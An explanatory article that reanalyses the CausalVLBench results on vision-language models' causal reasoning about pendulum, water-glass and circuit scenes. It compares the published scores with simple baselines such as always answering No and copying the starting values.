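shadow position = usual value + (shadow length − usual length)

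where the "usual" values are those calculated from the pendulum and the lamp. In every unaltered picture the term in brackets is zero, so the new program would produce exactly the same images. Yet it has an extra arrow from length to position. Only a picture with a directly altered shadow length could reveal it.

Brehmer and colleagues proved that the full distribution of before-and-after pairs is enough to recover both the causal variables and their graph, up to renaming and rescaling the variables, without knowing the intervention targets. Among pairs with the same target, the starting values and the target's new value can vary freely, and together they determine the rest of the second picture. A wrong set of variables or a wrong graph would not reproduce this pattern.

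The theorem requires interventions on each individual variable that completely cut the target off from its causes, with the noise unchanged within each pair. The variables must also be real numbers, each with its own noise term, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the pendulum's shadow, which is calculated exactly. On Causal Circuit, Brehmer and colleagues' method recovered all five arrows, while a comparison method that treated the variables as independent made five errors. But their method was trained on a large set of pairs, and it had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off. A VLM in CausalVLBench has the advantage of being given the four variables to look for, but it has only one pair.

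Images taken after an intervention can also reveal the direction of causal links that extra ordinary images leave unresolved. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, trained a system to find the causal graph behind images of simulated scenes. In a controlled test with dominoes, it recovered the true graph with 1,800 or 3,600 intervention records. With the same number of extra observations instead, it left six edges without a direction. The test used only three random seeds, and the system had learned to read the variables from labelled images.

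### Children and the gear toy

Young children can distinguish direct from indirect causes when they see the right interventions. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, used a toy with a switch and two interlocking gears, A and B. Both gears started to spin at once when the experimenter turned on the switch. A hidden control determined which of four causal structures the toy followed:

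- The switch spins A, and A pushes B.
- The switch spins B, and B pushes A.
- The switch spins each gear separately.
- Neither gear spins without the other.

With both gears in place, all four look the same. So the experimenter removed gear A, turned on the switch and let the child see whether B moved, then did the same with B removed. A missing gear cannot spin, so this procedure changes the switch while holding one gear fixed, like enlarging the ball while holding the water level fixed. If B stays still without A, but A spins without B, the switch affects B only through A.

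In the main test, 54 children each did two trials of choosing which of three pictures matched the toy. They chose correctly in 83 of the 108 trials, compared with about 36 expected from guessing. Their knowledge of gears does not explain this result, because the last two structures conflict with how real interlocking gears work, and the children did at least as well on those (81% correct) as on the chains (70%).

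Another 16 children saw the same gear movements, but the toy was turned to hide the switch. A gear might then be still because the other gear was missing or because the switch was off. These children chose at chance. In a related experiment, 36 children saw only one of the two gears tested alone, and they could not identify which gear was the cause. Success depended on knowing what the experimenter had done and on seeing the full set of tests. CausalVLBench's image-pair questions provide neither, since they do not name the target and show only one pair.

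The children's task was easier in other ways. They had three structures to choose from rather than hundreds, every part was either moving or still, and an adult picked the informative tests. When 40 children played with the toy freely, 28 happened to test each gear alone. Of the 18 who did so with a chain, only seven chose the right picture, while ten thought the switch spun each gear separately. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) tested children aged five to eight on a three-variable system and found that they could identify a chain from their own interventions from the age of six or seven.

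### Pairs that would settle the three graphs

A fair test would name the intervention target and show enough image pairs to determine the causal graph, with changes large enough to see. A few pairs are enough if there is no feedback and no effects are hidden in the chosen pairs.

For the pendulum, the four pairs in the table are enough if the lamp is to one side and the rod swings far enough. The water glass also needs four pairs: one each for ball size, hole position and water level, and one in which a large ball gets larger while the water level stays fixed. Causal Circuit needs five. In three of them, the arm moves from an empty part of the arc to one of the three buttons, a different one each time. The other two change the green and blue lights directly.

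A model given only some of these pairs should be able to answer "cannot tell", because for some questions the evidence supports no other answer.

A model that could recall the causal graph could answer correctly without using even a complete set of image pairs. The test therefore also needs scenes that look alike but follow different rules, such as one circuit in which green activates red and another in which red activates green.

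## Asking about each causal link in turn

Komanduri and colleagues presented CausalVLBench at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. In its structure test, a model sees only one image or one before-and-after pair, which is much less evidence than a full set of pairs. The model answers a Yes/No question about each possible arrow in the causal graph, and the researchers compare the resulting graph with the true one.

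### Twelve questions per scene

Each scene has 12 questions, one for each ordered pair of its four variables. Pendulum angle and shadow length, for example, have one question for each direction. Before the question, the prompt describes the setup, names the variables, states that they are "causally related" and asks for a simple Yes or No. The test is zero-shot, so the prompt contains no solved examples.

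The 12 answers fill a matrix, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The correct matrix for the pendulum has a row for each proposed cause and a column for each proposed effect:

| | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light position | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Shadow length | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Shadow position | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

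Accuracy is the percentage of the 12 answers that are correct. The other measure, structural Hamming distance (SHD), is the number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the model's graph into the true one, so a perfect graph has an SHD of 0.

Komanduri and colleagues tested nine models. Eight have publicly available weights and range from 7 to 32 billion parameters: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen-VL-Chat, IDEFICS2, OpenFlamingo, Otter, two sizes of DeepSeek-VL2, and Qwen2.5-VL. The ninth is Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each run used 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The published scores average three runs with different random seeds, except Gemini's, which comes from a single run because of rate limits.

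If every example comes with all 12 questions, a run produces 12,000 answers, but there are only 12 different questions, and the correct answer to each is the same for all 1,000 examples. The accuracies vary by at most 0.28 percentage points between seeds, so the averages are stable, but this is weak evidence of how a model would do on a new question or scene.

Each question has the same correct answer for every image, so a model that answers Yes for some images and No for others must get some wrong. A run without images would have been a useful control, but Komanduri and colleagues do not report one.

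### What a model scores by always answering No

In all three scenes, most of the 12 possible arrows are absent from the true graph. A responder that denies every causal link therefore gets most questions right without looking at the picture or knowing any physics. Its SHD equals the number of true arrows, since its graph is missing all of them.

| Scene | True arrows | Correct No answers | Accuracy | SHD |
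|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 8 of 12 | 66.7% | 4 |
| Water Flow | 3 | 9 of 12 | 75.0% | 3 |
| Causal Circuit | 5 | 7 of 12 | 58.3% | 5 |

The accuracy of this always-No baseline differs by nearly 17 points between scenes, so a score of 75% is no better than the baseline for the water glass but well above it for the coloured lights.

The next table gives the published accuracy in per cent, with the SHD in brackets.

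| Model | Pendulum, one image | Pendulum, pair | Water, one image | Water, pair | Circuit, one image | Circuit, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always No | 66.7 (4) | 66.7 (4) | 75.0 (3) | 75.0 (3) | 58.3 (5) | 58.3 (5) |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 89.9 (1.2) | 85.2 (1.7) | 76.3 (2.8) | 75.0 (3.0) | 62.4 (4.4) | 73.4 (3.2) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat 9B | 83.1 (1.0) | 87.9 (0.9) | 74.7 (2.0) | 68.1 (2.9) | 74.5 (3.0) | 75.7 (2.9) |
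| IDEFICS2 8B | 93.0 (0.8) | 98.1 (0.2) | 91.5 (1.0) | 75.0 (3.0) | 57.7 (5.0) | 58.7 (5.0) |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small 16B | 66.6 (4.0) | 69.1 (3.7) | 75.0 (3.0) | 75.0 (3.0) | 58.3 (5.0) | 58.8 (4.9) |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | 66.6 (4.0) | 67.6 (4.0) | 75.0 (3.0) | 75.0 (3.0) | 58.3 (5.0) | 58.3 (5.0) |
| Otter 9B | 50.0 (5.0) | 49.6 (4.9) | 50.2 (4.0) | 50.0 (5.0) | 51.4 (5.2) | 62.4 (3.7) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 27B | 66.7 (4.0) | 66.7 (4.0) | 75.0 (3.0) | 75.0 (3.0) | 58.3 (5.0) | 58.3 (5.0) |
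| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 75.1 (2.9) | 80.1 (2.3) | 75.5 (2.9) | 62.1 (4.6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 (0) | 94.4 (0.7) | 91.6 (1.0) | 80.7 (2.3) | 73.2 (3.2) | 76.9 (2.8) |

On single images, OpenFlamingo and both DeepSeek-VL2 models match the always-No baseline in all three scenes. The larger DeepSeek model also matches it on all three kinds of pair, and the other two are within 2.5 points. All three models probably answered No almost every time, even though the prompt states that the variables are causally related.

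A match in a single scene is weaker evidence, because a model can reach the same score with a mixture of right and wrong Yes answers. Precision and recall help distinguish the two cases. Precision is the percentage of a model's Yes answers that are correct, and recall is the percentage of true arrows it finds. IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-OneVision both score 75.0% on water pairs, with 50% precision and 66.7% recall. These figures correspond to four Yes answers from each model, two of them correct. The two false arrows and one missed arrow make three errors, the same number as always answering No.

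Qwen2.5-VL's 75.1% on single water images is another such coincidence, because the model found all three true arrows but added about three false ones. Komanduri and colleagues give precision and recall for only four models, not including OpenFlamingo or DeepSeek-VL2. But those two models could match the baseline by coincidence only if their right and wrong Yes answers balanced in all three scenes.

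Otter did worse than the baseline in five of its six results, with scores near 50%. On single pendulum images, it never linked a pair of variables in both directions, whereas random answers would do so for about a quarter of the pairs. Its answers on those images were therefore not random, even though random guessing would also score near 50%.

### Which scene was hardest

Five models clearly beat the baseline on the pendulum, and two of them, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini, reconstructed the whole graph from single images. Only Gemini clearly beat the baseline in all six columns of the table.

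Komanduri and colleagues conclude that models infer the graphs of the pendulum and the water glass more accurately than the circuit's. They suggest this is because the first two follow natural laws, while somebody designed the circuit's rules. The nine models' raw averages on single images are consistent with that conclusion, at 79.5% for the pendulum, 76.0% for the water glass and 63.3% for the circuit.

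Subtracting the always-No baseline changes the ranking of the scenes. The averages are 12.9 points above the baseline for the pendulum, 5.0 for the circuit and 1.0 for the water glass. On pairs, the water glass average is 2.3 points below the baseline. By this measure the water glass was the hardest scene despite its familiar physics, so the scores give little support to the explanation that natural systems are easier.

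The answer key may cause part of the difficulty. The four models with published precision and recall all found every true water arrow on single images, so their only errors were extra arrows. Some of these, such as the one from water flow to water level, are reasonable for a real glass as it drains.

For the circuit, the problem was missing arrows. Gemini found 35.6% of the true arrows on single images, or about 1.8 out of five, and made practically no false claims. Qwen2.5-VL found about 2.1. A person could assume that pressing a button turns on its light, and so answer Yes only to the three questions about whether the robot arm affects each light. That person would miss the two invented links from green and blue to red but still score 83.3%, with an SHD of 2. No model reached this score with one image or two. The invented rule therefore can't fully explain the low circuit scores, since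 even the best models missed some arrows that a person could guess.

One possible reason is that a picture shows at most one pressed button. A model might accept that the arm affects a light when that light is on and deny it when the light is off. This would explain why Gemini found a fractional number of arrows on average, since a model that gave the same answers to every picture would find a whole number. It cannot be confirmed from the published scores, which are averages over all 12 questions.

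### Why accuracy and SHD can disagree

On single pendulum images, Qwen-VL-Chat has an accuracy of 83.1%, or about two wrong answers out of 12, and an SHD of only 1.0. LLaVA-OneVision has a higher accuracy, 89.9%, but a worse SHD of 1.2.

Two wrong answers about the same two variables can count as one correction. This happens when a model reverses an arrow by answering "no" for the true direction and "yes" for the false one. It can also happen when a model answers "yes" in both directions for two unconnected variables. The published figures fit a scoring rule under which each pair of variables adds at most one to the SHD.

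We can see which error Qwen-VL-Chat made from its bidirectionality score, which Komanduri and colleagues also report. Bidirectionality is the fraction of the six variable pairs that a model links in both directions. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 0.167 for the pendulum, so it linked one pair both ways.

If that pair had a true arrow in one direction, the two-way link would account for only one of the wrong answers. The other would concern different variables, and the SHD would be 2. The pair must therefore have no true arrow, which leaves only two candidates in the pendulum graph: pendulum angle with light position, and shadow length with shadow position. Either pair would fit the numbers. If it was the two shadow variables, the model labelled a correlation from shared causes as causation in both directions.

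LLaVA-OneVision made a similar error on the same images. It found all four true arrows and added 1.2 false ones on average, but almost never linked a pair both ways. Adding the reverse of a true arrow would have created a two-way link, so nearly all its false arrows must also join the lamp and the pendulum or the two shadow variables.

On single images of the water glass, Qwen-VL-Chat gave about three wrong answers, with an SHD of 2.0 and no two-way links. It most likely reversed one arrow and made one other error. IDEFICS2 made one error, and its bidirectionality of 0.167 shows that it accepted a true arrow in both directions. The extra link could run from water flow to water level, from water level to ball size, or from water flow to hole position.

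Komanduri and colleagues also calculate a cyclicity score, which is zero if no path of arrows returns to its start:

c = Tr(e^(A∘A)) − n

Here A is the matrix of answers, n is the number of variables, A∘A multiplies each entry by itself, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. They find that models with more two-way links also have higher cyclicity, and infer that the models do not distinguish direction from the absence of cycles. But a two-way link is already a cycle, so the two measures have to rise together. A single two-way link with no other loop gives

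c = e + 1/e − 2 ≈ 1.086

This is exactly the published value for every model with one two-way link, including Qwen-VL-Chat on the pendulum and IDEFICS2 on the water glass. In these cases the cyclicity score gives no information beyond the bidirectionality score.

### One image compared with a pair

Komanduri and colleagues report that performance "degrades for most models" with before-and-after pairs, although pairs often help with the circuit. On their conference poster, they repeat that pairs tend to make structure inference worse. A pair should help a model that can use visual evidence because it shows the result of an intervention, even though one pair leaves most of the graph undetermined.

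The published accuracies do not support this as a general statement. Across the 27 comparisons (nine models on three scenes), accuracy rose in 11, fell in nine and stayed the same in seven.

| Scene | Rises | Falls | Unchanged | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 3 | 2 | +0.3 |
| Water Flow | 1 | 5 | 3 | −3.4 |
| Causal Circuit | 6 | 1 | 2 | +1.7 |
| All three | 11 | 9 | 7 | −0.5 |

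The result is almost the same when counted by SHD, with ten improvements, eight declines and nine ties. Averaged over the three scenes, four models did better with pairs, four did worse and one stayed the same. The statement is true of the water glass, where five of the nine models did worse. It is also true of three of the better models, Gemini, IDEFICS2 and Qwen2.5-VL, which lost between 2.8 and 4.3 points on average.

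Many of the changes are small. Several models answered No almost every time in both conditions, so for them the comparison doesn't show whether a second picture is useful. If we leave out changes of one point or less, eight increases and seven decreases remain.

Another problem with the water comparison is that the text changed along with the number of images. Only the single-image prompt includes the statement that the ball affects both the water level and the water flow. This statement reveals one of the three true arrows, from ball size to water level, but also encourages a wrong Yes about ball size and water flow.

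The next table shows how the answers changed for the four models with published recall. The figures are averages per example, calculated from accuracy and recall, so they are approximate.

| Model | True water arrows found, one image | True arrows found, pair | False arrows added, one image | False arrows added, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| IDEFICS2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
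| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

All four models found every true arrow with one image but lost at least one with a pair of images. LLaVA-OneVision and IDEFICS2 each lost exactly one. If that was the arrow from ball size to water level, the missing sentence, rather than the second image, could explain the loss. Gemini lost about 1.4 arrows, so the missing sentence probably doesn't fully explain its loss.

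Qwen2.5-VL is the only model whose accuracy on the water glass rose when it was asked about each pair in turn, from 75.1% to 80.1%. It didn't get better at finding causes, but its Yes answers fell from about six per example to three, which removed more false links than true ones. Because most correct answers are No, a model can improve its accuracy just by saying Yes less often.

A model's accuracy can fall without its use of the images getting worse. Gemini dropped from 100% to 94.4% on the pendulum because it missed some true arrows. Someone relying on the image pair would also miss them whenever an effect was too small to see, or when the intervention changed a shadow and nothing else moved. Gemini's lower score could therefore reflect closer attention to the evidence than Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged 100%, but the test has no way to reward that attention.

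The circuit prompts are a better basis for comparison because they describe the scene in nearly the same words. LLaVA-OneVision's recall there rose from 29.9% with one image to 44.4% with a pair, and its precision rose from 58.3% to 85.2%. Gemini's recall rose from 35.6% to 47.8%, while its precision remained at about 99%. Both models found more true arrows without adding more false ones, which is what useful visual evidence would produce. But Qwen2.5-VL's recall fell from 41.3% to 8.9%.

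Even for the circuit, the pair prompt has an extra sentence explaining that one variable changed first and that others may have changed as a result. This sentence might make a model more likely to accept causal links. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the difference between the pictures, one could keep the pair prompt and show the same picture twice. If the scores still rose, the wording would be the cause.

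### "Causes" and "directly causes"

The prompt is also inconsistent with the question. Its instruction is "to determine whether A causes B", whereas the question is whether A *directly* causes B to change. An indirect cause should therefore get a Yes under the instruction but a No under the question, and the answer key follows the question.

Of the 36 questions across the three scenes, only the one about ball size and water flow depends on the word "directly". In the pendulum graph, every cause is direct. In the circuit, the robot arm affects the red light through the green and blue lights, but it also has its own arrow to red, so the answer is Yes either way. The benchmark therefore hardly tests whether models can tell direct causes from indirect ones.

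A model that ignored the word "direct" but was otherwise perfect would get 11 of the 12 water questions right, or 91.7%, with an SHD of 1. Gemini scored 91.6% on single water images, with an SHD of 1.0. It found all three true arrows, added one false arrow and almost never linked a pair both ways. The false arrow must therefore connect two variables that have no arrow between them in the true graph, and the obvious candidate is the arrow from ball size to water flow. The prompt in that condition states that the ball affects the flow, so if this was Gemini's error, it followed the text it was given.

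The prompts for the benchmark's other two tasks also call the circuit's two invented links indirect, although the graph counts them as direct. Models don't see that wording in the structure test, so it cannot have influenced these scores. But if the links were counted as indirect, the circuit would have three arrows instead of five, the always-No baseline would rise to 75%, and a model that linked only the robot arm to the lights would get a perfect score.

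The circuit's equations support the graph rather than the prompt. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of natural scenes, credits CausalVLBench with "unambiguous ground truth". This is true only of the program's equations, since the English descriptions of them are ambiguous.

### Asking for an explanation first

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Komanduri and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini. They first had each model describe the objects and explain the relations between the variables, then added this explanation to the prompt and asked for the final answer.

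| Scene and images | Qwen2.5-VL, direct answer | Qwen2.5-VL, reasoning first | Gemini, direct answer | Gemini, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, one image | 100 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.1 |
| Pendulum, pair | 100 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 87.5 |
| Water, one image | 75.1 | 84.0 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| Water, pair | 80.1 | 74.9 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| Circuit, one image | 75.5 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 70.7 |
| Circuit, pair | 62.1 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 72.4 |

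Accuracy fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. All three rises were for the water glass, and the largest was Qwen2.5-VL's gain of 8.9 points on single images. On average, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with one image and 4.8 points with a pair.

Komanduri and colleagues consider the results inconclusive across all their tasks. They suggest that long explanations might use up the model's context length, the amount of text and image data it can process at once. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's losses, since they list its context length as one million tokens and the explanations they print are a few short paragraphs.

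The instructions may have contributed to the larger drop with pairs. For pairs, the request for reasoning includes an instruction to decide which variables changed "according to the rules provided". The structure test provides no rules, because the model has to infer them. The wording would suit the benchmark's other tasks, where the prompt does list the rules.

One of Gemini's explanations for a single pendulum image suggests that the model may have been recalling general optics. In it, Gemini places the light at the top, the pendulum in the middle and the shadow at the bottom, then describes in general terms how a lamp and a pendulum affect a shadow, for example that a light directly overhead makes the shadow short. It doesn't mention the angle of this pendulum or the length of this shadow, and nearly all of the explanation would apply equally well to any other picture in the dataset. However,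 this is only one example, and a written explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

### The age of the models

The nine models range from OpenFlamingo, Otter and Qwen-VL-Chat, all from 2023, to Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025. Komanduri and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude for lack of resources, and encouraged others to test them.

No rerun of the 12-question test on the leading models of 2026 appears to have come out by December of that year. The closest is work by Yu, Li and Ma (2026), in *From Prompts to Tokens*, who built a model called BridgeVLM that infers a causal graph from several images and uses it inside the language model. On CausalVLBench, it raised the F1 score for causal structure from 33.4% to 75.1%. F1 combines precision and recall:

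F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a better measure than accuracy for graphs with few arrows, because a model that always answers No finds no true arrows and gets an F1 of 0. However, BridgeVLM was specially trained in causal structure, so its score doesn't indicate how a general-purpose model of 2026 would do on the same questions. *CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 14 models on causal questions about single images of physical scenes, but used different tasks.

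## Finding what was changed and predicting what follows

In CausalVLBench's two other tasks, the prompt states the causal graph as a list of rules in English, so a model gains no advantage from remembering that lamps affect shadows. In intervention-target prediction, the model sees a before-and-after pair of images and names the variable that was changed from outside. In counterfactual prediction, it sees one image and predicts the values of all four variables after a hypothetical change.

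A model can give a wrong answer for three reasons. It may fail to detect the differences between two pictures. It may detect them but fail to identify the change that caused them. Or it may identify that change but fail to predict its effects.

### Working back to the source

The pendulum rules state the four arrows from the angle and the light to the two shadow variables, and they rule out any others.

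Suppose that the light stays at 60 while the rod swings from 0 to 40, and the shadow becomes longer and moves. We can find the intervention target by elimination:

- Light position is the same in both pictures, so it is not the target.
- Shadow length changed, but a change in shadow length cannot move the rod.
- Shadow position changed, but it cannot move the rod either.
- Pendulum angle is the only candidate left, and it explains both changes in the shadow.

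The target is always the changed variable from which all the other changes follow. A single pair is enough to identify the target, even though it leaves most of the causal graph undetermined. The target can also be identified when its effects are hidden, as long as its own change is visible. For example, if the rod swings slightly under an overhead lamp and the shadow stays at its minimum length, the rod's movement can still be seen.

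Komanduri and colleagues quote an explanation in which Gemini 2.0 Flash describes a pair of images with the same rod, light and shadow length but different shadow positions, and concludes that shadow position was the intervention target. The logic is sound if the description is accurate.

The question is worded oddly, as "From the first to the second image, which variable changes first?" Two still images cannot show which change came first, and a lamp and its shadow move together anyway. But in the instructions before the question, the model is asked for the "likely root cause" of the other changes, so a careful reader can work out what "first" means.

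### Scores close to guessing

The pendulum and circuit prompts allow four answers, so random guessing scores 25%. The water prompt leaves out water flow and allows only three, so guessing scores 33%. The table gives percentage accuracy with zero and eight solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Pendulum, none | Pendulum, eight | Water, none | Water, eight | Circuit, none | Circuit, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
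| Random guess | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 26.2 | 27.1 | 43.1 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat 9B | 24.9 | 24.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| IDEFICS2 8B | 29.0 | 24.3 | 34.8 | 33.5 | 10.2 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small 16B | 25.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 72.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | 24.8 | 25.2 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 9.8 | 32.3 |
| Otter 9B | 26.6 | 23.0 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 24.3 |
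| DeepSeek-VL2 27B | 31.9 | – | 44.4 | – | 66.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.3 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 47.4 | 37.6 | 55.7 | 10.5 | 66.1 |

Without examples, six of the nine models score within five points of guessing on the pendulum, and six do on the water glass. Komanduri and colleagues found that several models gave one answer far more often than the others. On the pendulum, some answered "light position" for most pairs, perhaps because the light is the most noticeable object. If each variable is the target equally often, always giving the same answer scores the same as guessing.

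Gemini was the only model that clearly improved with examples in all three scenes. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL had the best scores on the pendulum and the water glass, but with eight it fell almost to chance. DeepSeek-VL2-Small dropped to zero in every scene. Guessing could not produce zero over thousands of questions, so the model had probably stopped giving permitted answers. Eight examples plus the test question add up to 18 images, which may be more than it can process.

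### Five scores near 10%

On the circuit, five models score between 9.1% and 10.5% without examples, far below chance. This suggests that they all repeat the same answer and that this answer is rarely correct.

The counterfactual scores indicate which answer it is. For each model, Komanduri and colleagues report a score for each intervention target and an overall average weighted by how often each variable was the target. Without examples, OpenFlamingo scored 14.26% when the target was the blue light, 0% for the other three targets, and 3.9% overall. The blue light must therefore have been the target in about 27% of the questions (3.9 ÷ 14.26).

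Solving the same kind of equation with other models' scores gives shares of about 29% for the green light, 35% for the red light and only 9% for the robot arm. These shares reproduce all nine models' overall scores to within about 0.3 points.

If the target task has the same mix, a model that always answers "robot arm" scores about 9%, one that always answers "red light" scores about 35%, and one that names a light at random scores about 30%. The five low scores fit a habit of answering "robot arm", but this is an inference from averages that only a count of the models' individual answers could confirm. The habit would make sense because the rules put the arm at the source of everything else, so someone who read the rules and ignored the pictures would name it as the root cause.

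With eight examples, the scores of Qwen-VL-Chat, IDEFICS2, OpenFlamingo and Otter rise to between 24% and 33%, which is roughly what naming lights at random would give. The models may have learned from the examples only that the arm is seldom the answer.

Gemini scored 66.1% with eight examples, and DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored 72.9% with none. Repeating a single answer could not score much above 35%, so these models must have used the pictures. Komanduri and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek result to training that suits reasoning with a concrete set of rules. But the pendulum and water prompts also contain concrete rules, and the same model scored 25.5% and 35.8% on them. The pictures may matter more, because the circuit images are larger and a light coming on is easier to see than a shadow moving by a few pixels.

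### Taking the rules away

Komanduri and colleagues also ran three models without the causal rules in the prompt. A model that had been using the rules should do worse without them, but Gemini did much better on the circuit.

| Examples in the prompt | Gemini on the circuit, with rules | Gemini on the circuit, without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 43.1 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 81.8 |
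| 8 | 66.1 | 81.4 |

Komanduri and colleagues call this counterintuitive. It is less surprising if the rules made Gemini more likely to answer "robot arm". Without them, Gemini had to rely on the pictures and examples, and it named the right target about four times out of five. So it could see most of the changes in the circuit, and poor perception can't explain its 10.5% score.

Without the rules, accuracy on target prediction fell in 18 comparisons, rose in 17 and stayed the same in one, across three models, three scenes and four numbers of examples. These scores don't support the paper's general conclusion that performance usually declines without the rules, sometimes only marginally. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the pendulum and the circuit never changed by more than a point, so the rules seem to have made almost no difference to its answers there.

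Yu and colleagues designed BridgeVLM to overcome this weak connection between written rules and images. They report that it reaches 54.4% accuracy on CausalVLBench's intervention tasks, compared with 33.2% when the causal information comes through the prompt. Gemini, given the rules and eight examples, averages 56.4% on target prediction over the three scenes, although the test conditions may differ.

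Choosing the prompt's examples so that each possible target appeared among them made little difference to Gemini on the pendulum, where its score with eight examples was 44.3% instead of 47.4%. On the circuit, its score fell from 66.1% to 41.6%. The uneven mix of targets could explain this drop. The arm is rarely the target in randomly chosen circuit examples, but a balanced set makes it look as common as the lights. If this explanation is right, Gemini improved with random examples partly by learning which answers were frequent. Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, relied heavily on whichever example came first.

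The second change was to ask the models to reason step by step before answering, with no solved examples. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 32.1% to 54.8% on the circuit but got worse on the pendulum (44.3% to 36.5%) and the water glass (48.4% to 33.0%). Gemini gained less than three points on both the pendulum and the water glass. On the circuit it fell from 10.5% to 9.1%, so writing out its reasoning evidently did not stop it from naming the wrong variable there.

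### Working forward from a change

Counterfactual prediction depends less on a model's visual perception because the prompt gives the starting value of every variable in words such as "left" or "short". The prompt also gives a new value for one named variable, and the model must predict the final values of all four. The score is the percentage of values predicted correctly.

These scores are much higher than those for target prediction. Without examples, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini all score about 80% or more in every scene. But most of the correct values are already in the prompt. As Komanduri and colleagues point out, a model can earn part of its score by repeating the starting values.

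A responder could fill in the new value of the changed variable and copy the other three. If the change is to shadow length, all four values are correct, because shadow length affects none of the other variables. If the change is to the pendulum angle, at least two are correct, because the angle is given and the light does not move. The shadow values may also be correct, if the shadow changes too little to alter the words that describe it. The following table gives the lowest score this strategy could get, using the mix of targets worked out from the published averages (about equal for the pendulum and the water glass).

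| Scene | Copying, at least | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Water Flow | 67 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Causal Circuit | 81 | 94.9 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

Most of each score could therefore come from copying. Without examples, OpenFlamingo scored 22.4% on the pendulum, less than copying would have scored, so it had probably not understood what form the answer should take. With two examples it reached 82.6%, perhaps largely by copying. Gemini, also given two examples, scored only 2.3 points higher, although OpenFlamingo performed at chance in finding intervention targets.

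### What happens to the shadow

The breakdown by changed variable is more informative than the average.

| Variable changed on the pendulum | OpenFlamingo, eight examples | Qwen2.5-VL, none | Qwen2.5-VL, eight | Gemini, none | Gemini, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 69.0 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| Light position | 67.1 | 65.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
| Shadow length | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
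| Shadow position | 91.4 | 98.6 | 100 | 92.5 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini are nearly perfect when someone changes the shadow directly, which requires only copying the other three values. When someone changes the angle or the light, two of the four values are again easy. If a model gets both of those right, they contribute 50 points, and the rest of the score comes from the two shadow variables:

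shadow accuracy = 2 × score − 100

If the model got all the easy values right, a score of 65% means that only about 30% of the shadow values were correct, and a score of 77% means about 54%. If it missed some easy values, its shadow accuracy was higher. Each shadow variable has three possible values, so random guessing would get 33%. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL did no better than that. With eight examples, it reached about 48% after changes to the angle and 54% after changes to the light.

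In one of its printed explanations, Gemini follows the causal arrows but still gets the prediction wrong. The pendulum is on the left, the light moves from left to right, and the shadow is initially "short". Gemini correctly leaves the pendulum where it is and changes both shadow variables, but it predicts that the shadow becomes "long". Under the scene's equations, a pendulum swung to the left with the light on the right lies roughly along the light rays. If "left" and "right" each cover a third of the possible range, the shadow is always less than 5 units long, on a scale from 3 to about 12, so it should stay "short".

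The rules may have contributed to the mistake. They specify that moving the light changes the shadow's length, but not by how much or in which direction. A model that applies them literally will replace "short" with another word even when "short" is still correct.

The words also make some questions impossible to answer with certainty. Suppose the light is at 60, the rod hangs straight down, and the question is what happens if the rod moves to the "right". That word covers both an angle of 15, where the shadow would be 8.9 units long, and an angle of 40, where it would be 11.2. If the three length words divide the range equally, the first shadow is "medium" and the second is "long". Even a perfect reasoner would get some of these questions wrong, so we can't treat every error on shadow values as a failure to work out the effects of a change.

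In the water glass scene, the image can show information that the words leave out. If a ball grows from one third of a unit to a full unit, the water rises by about one unit, so a level of 2.7 becomes 3.7 and a level of 3.5 becomes 4.5. If the words divide the range equally, both glasses start at "medium", but only the second ends at "high". The viewer has to see how full the glass is, which means estimating how much water it held before the ball went in.

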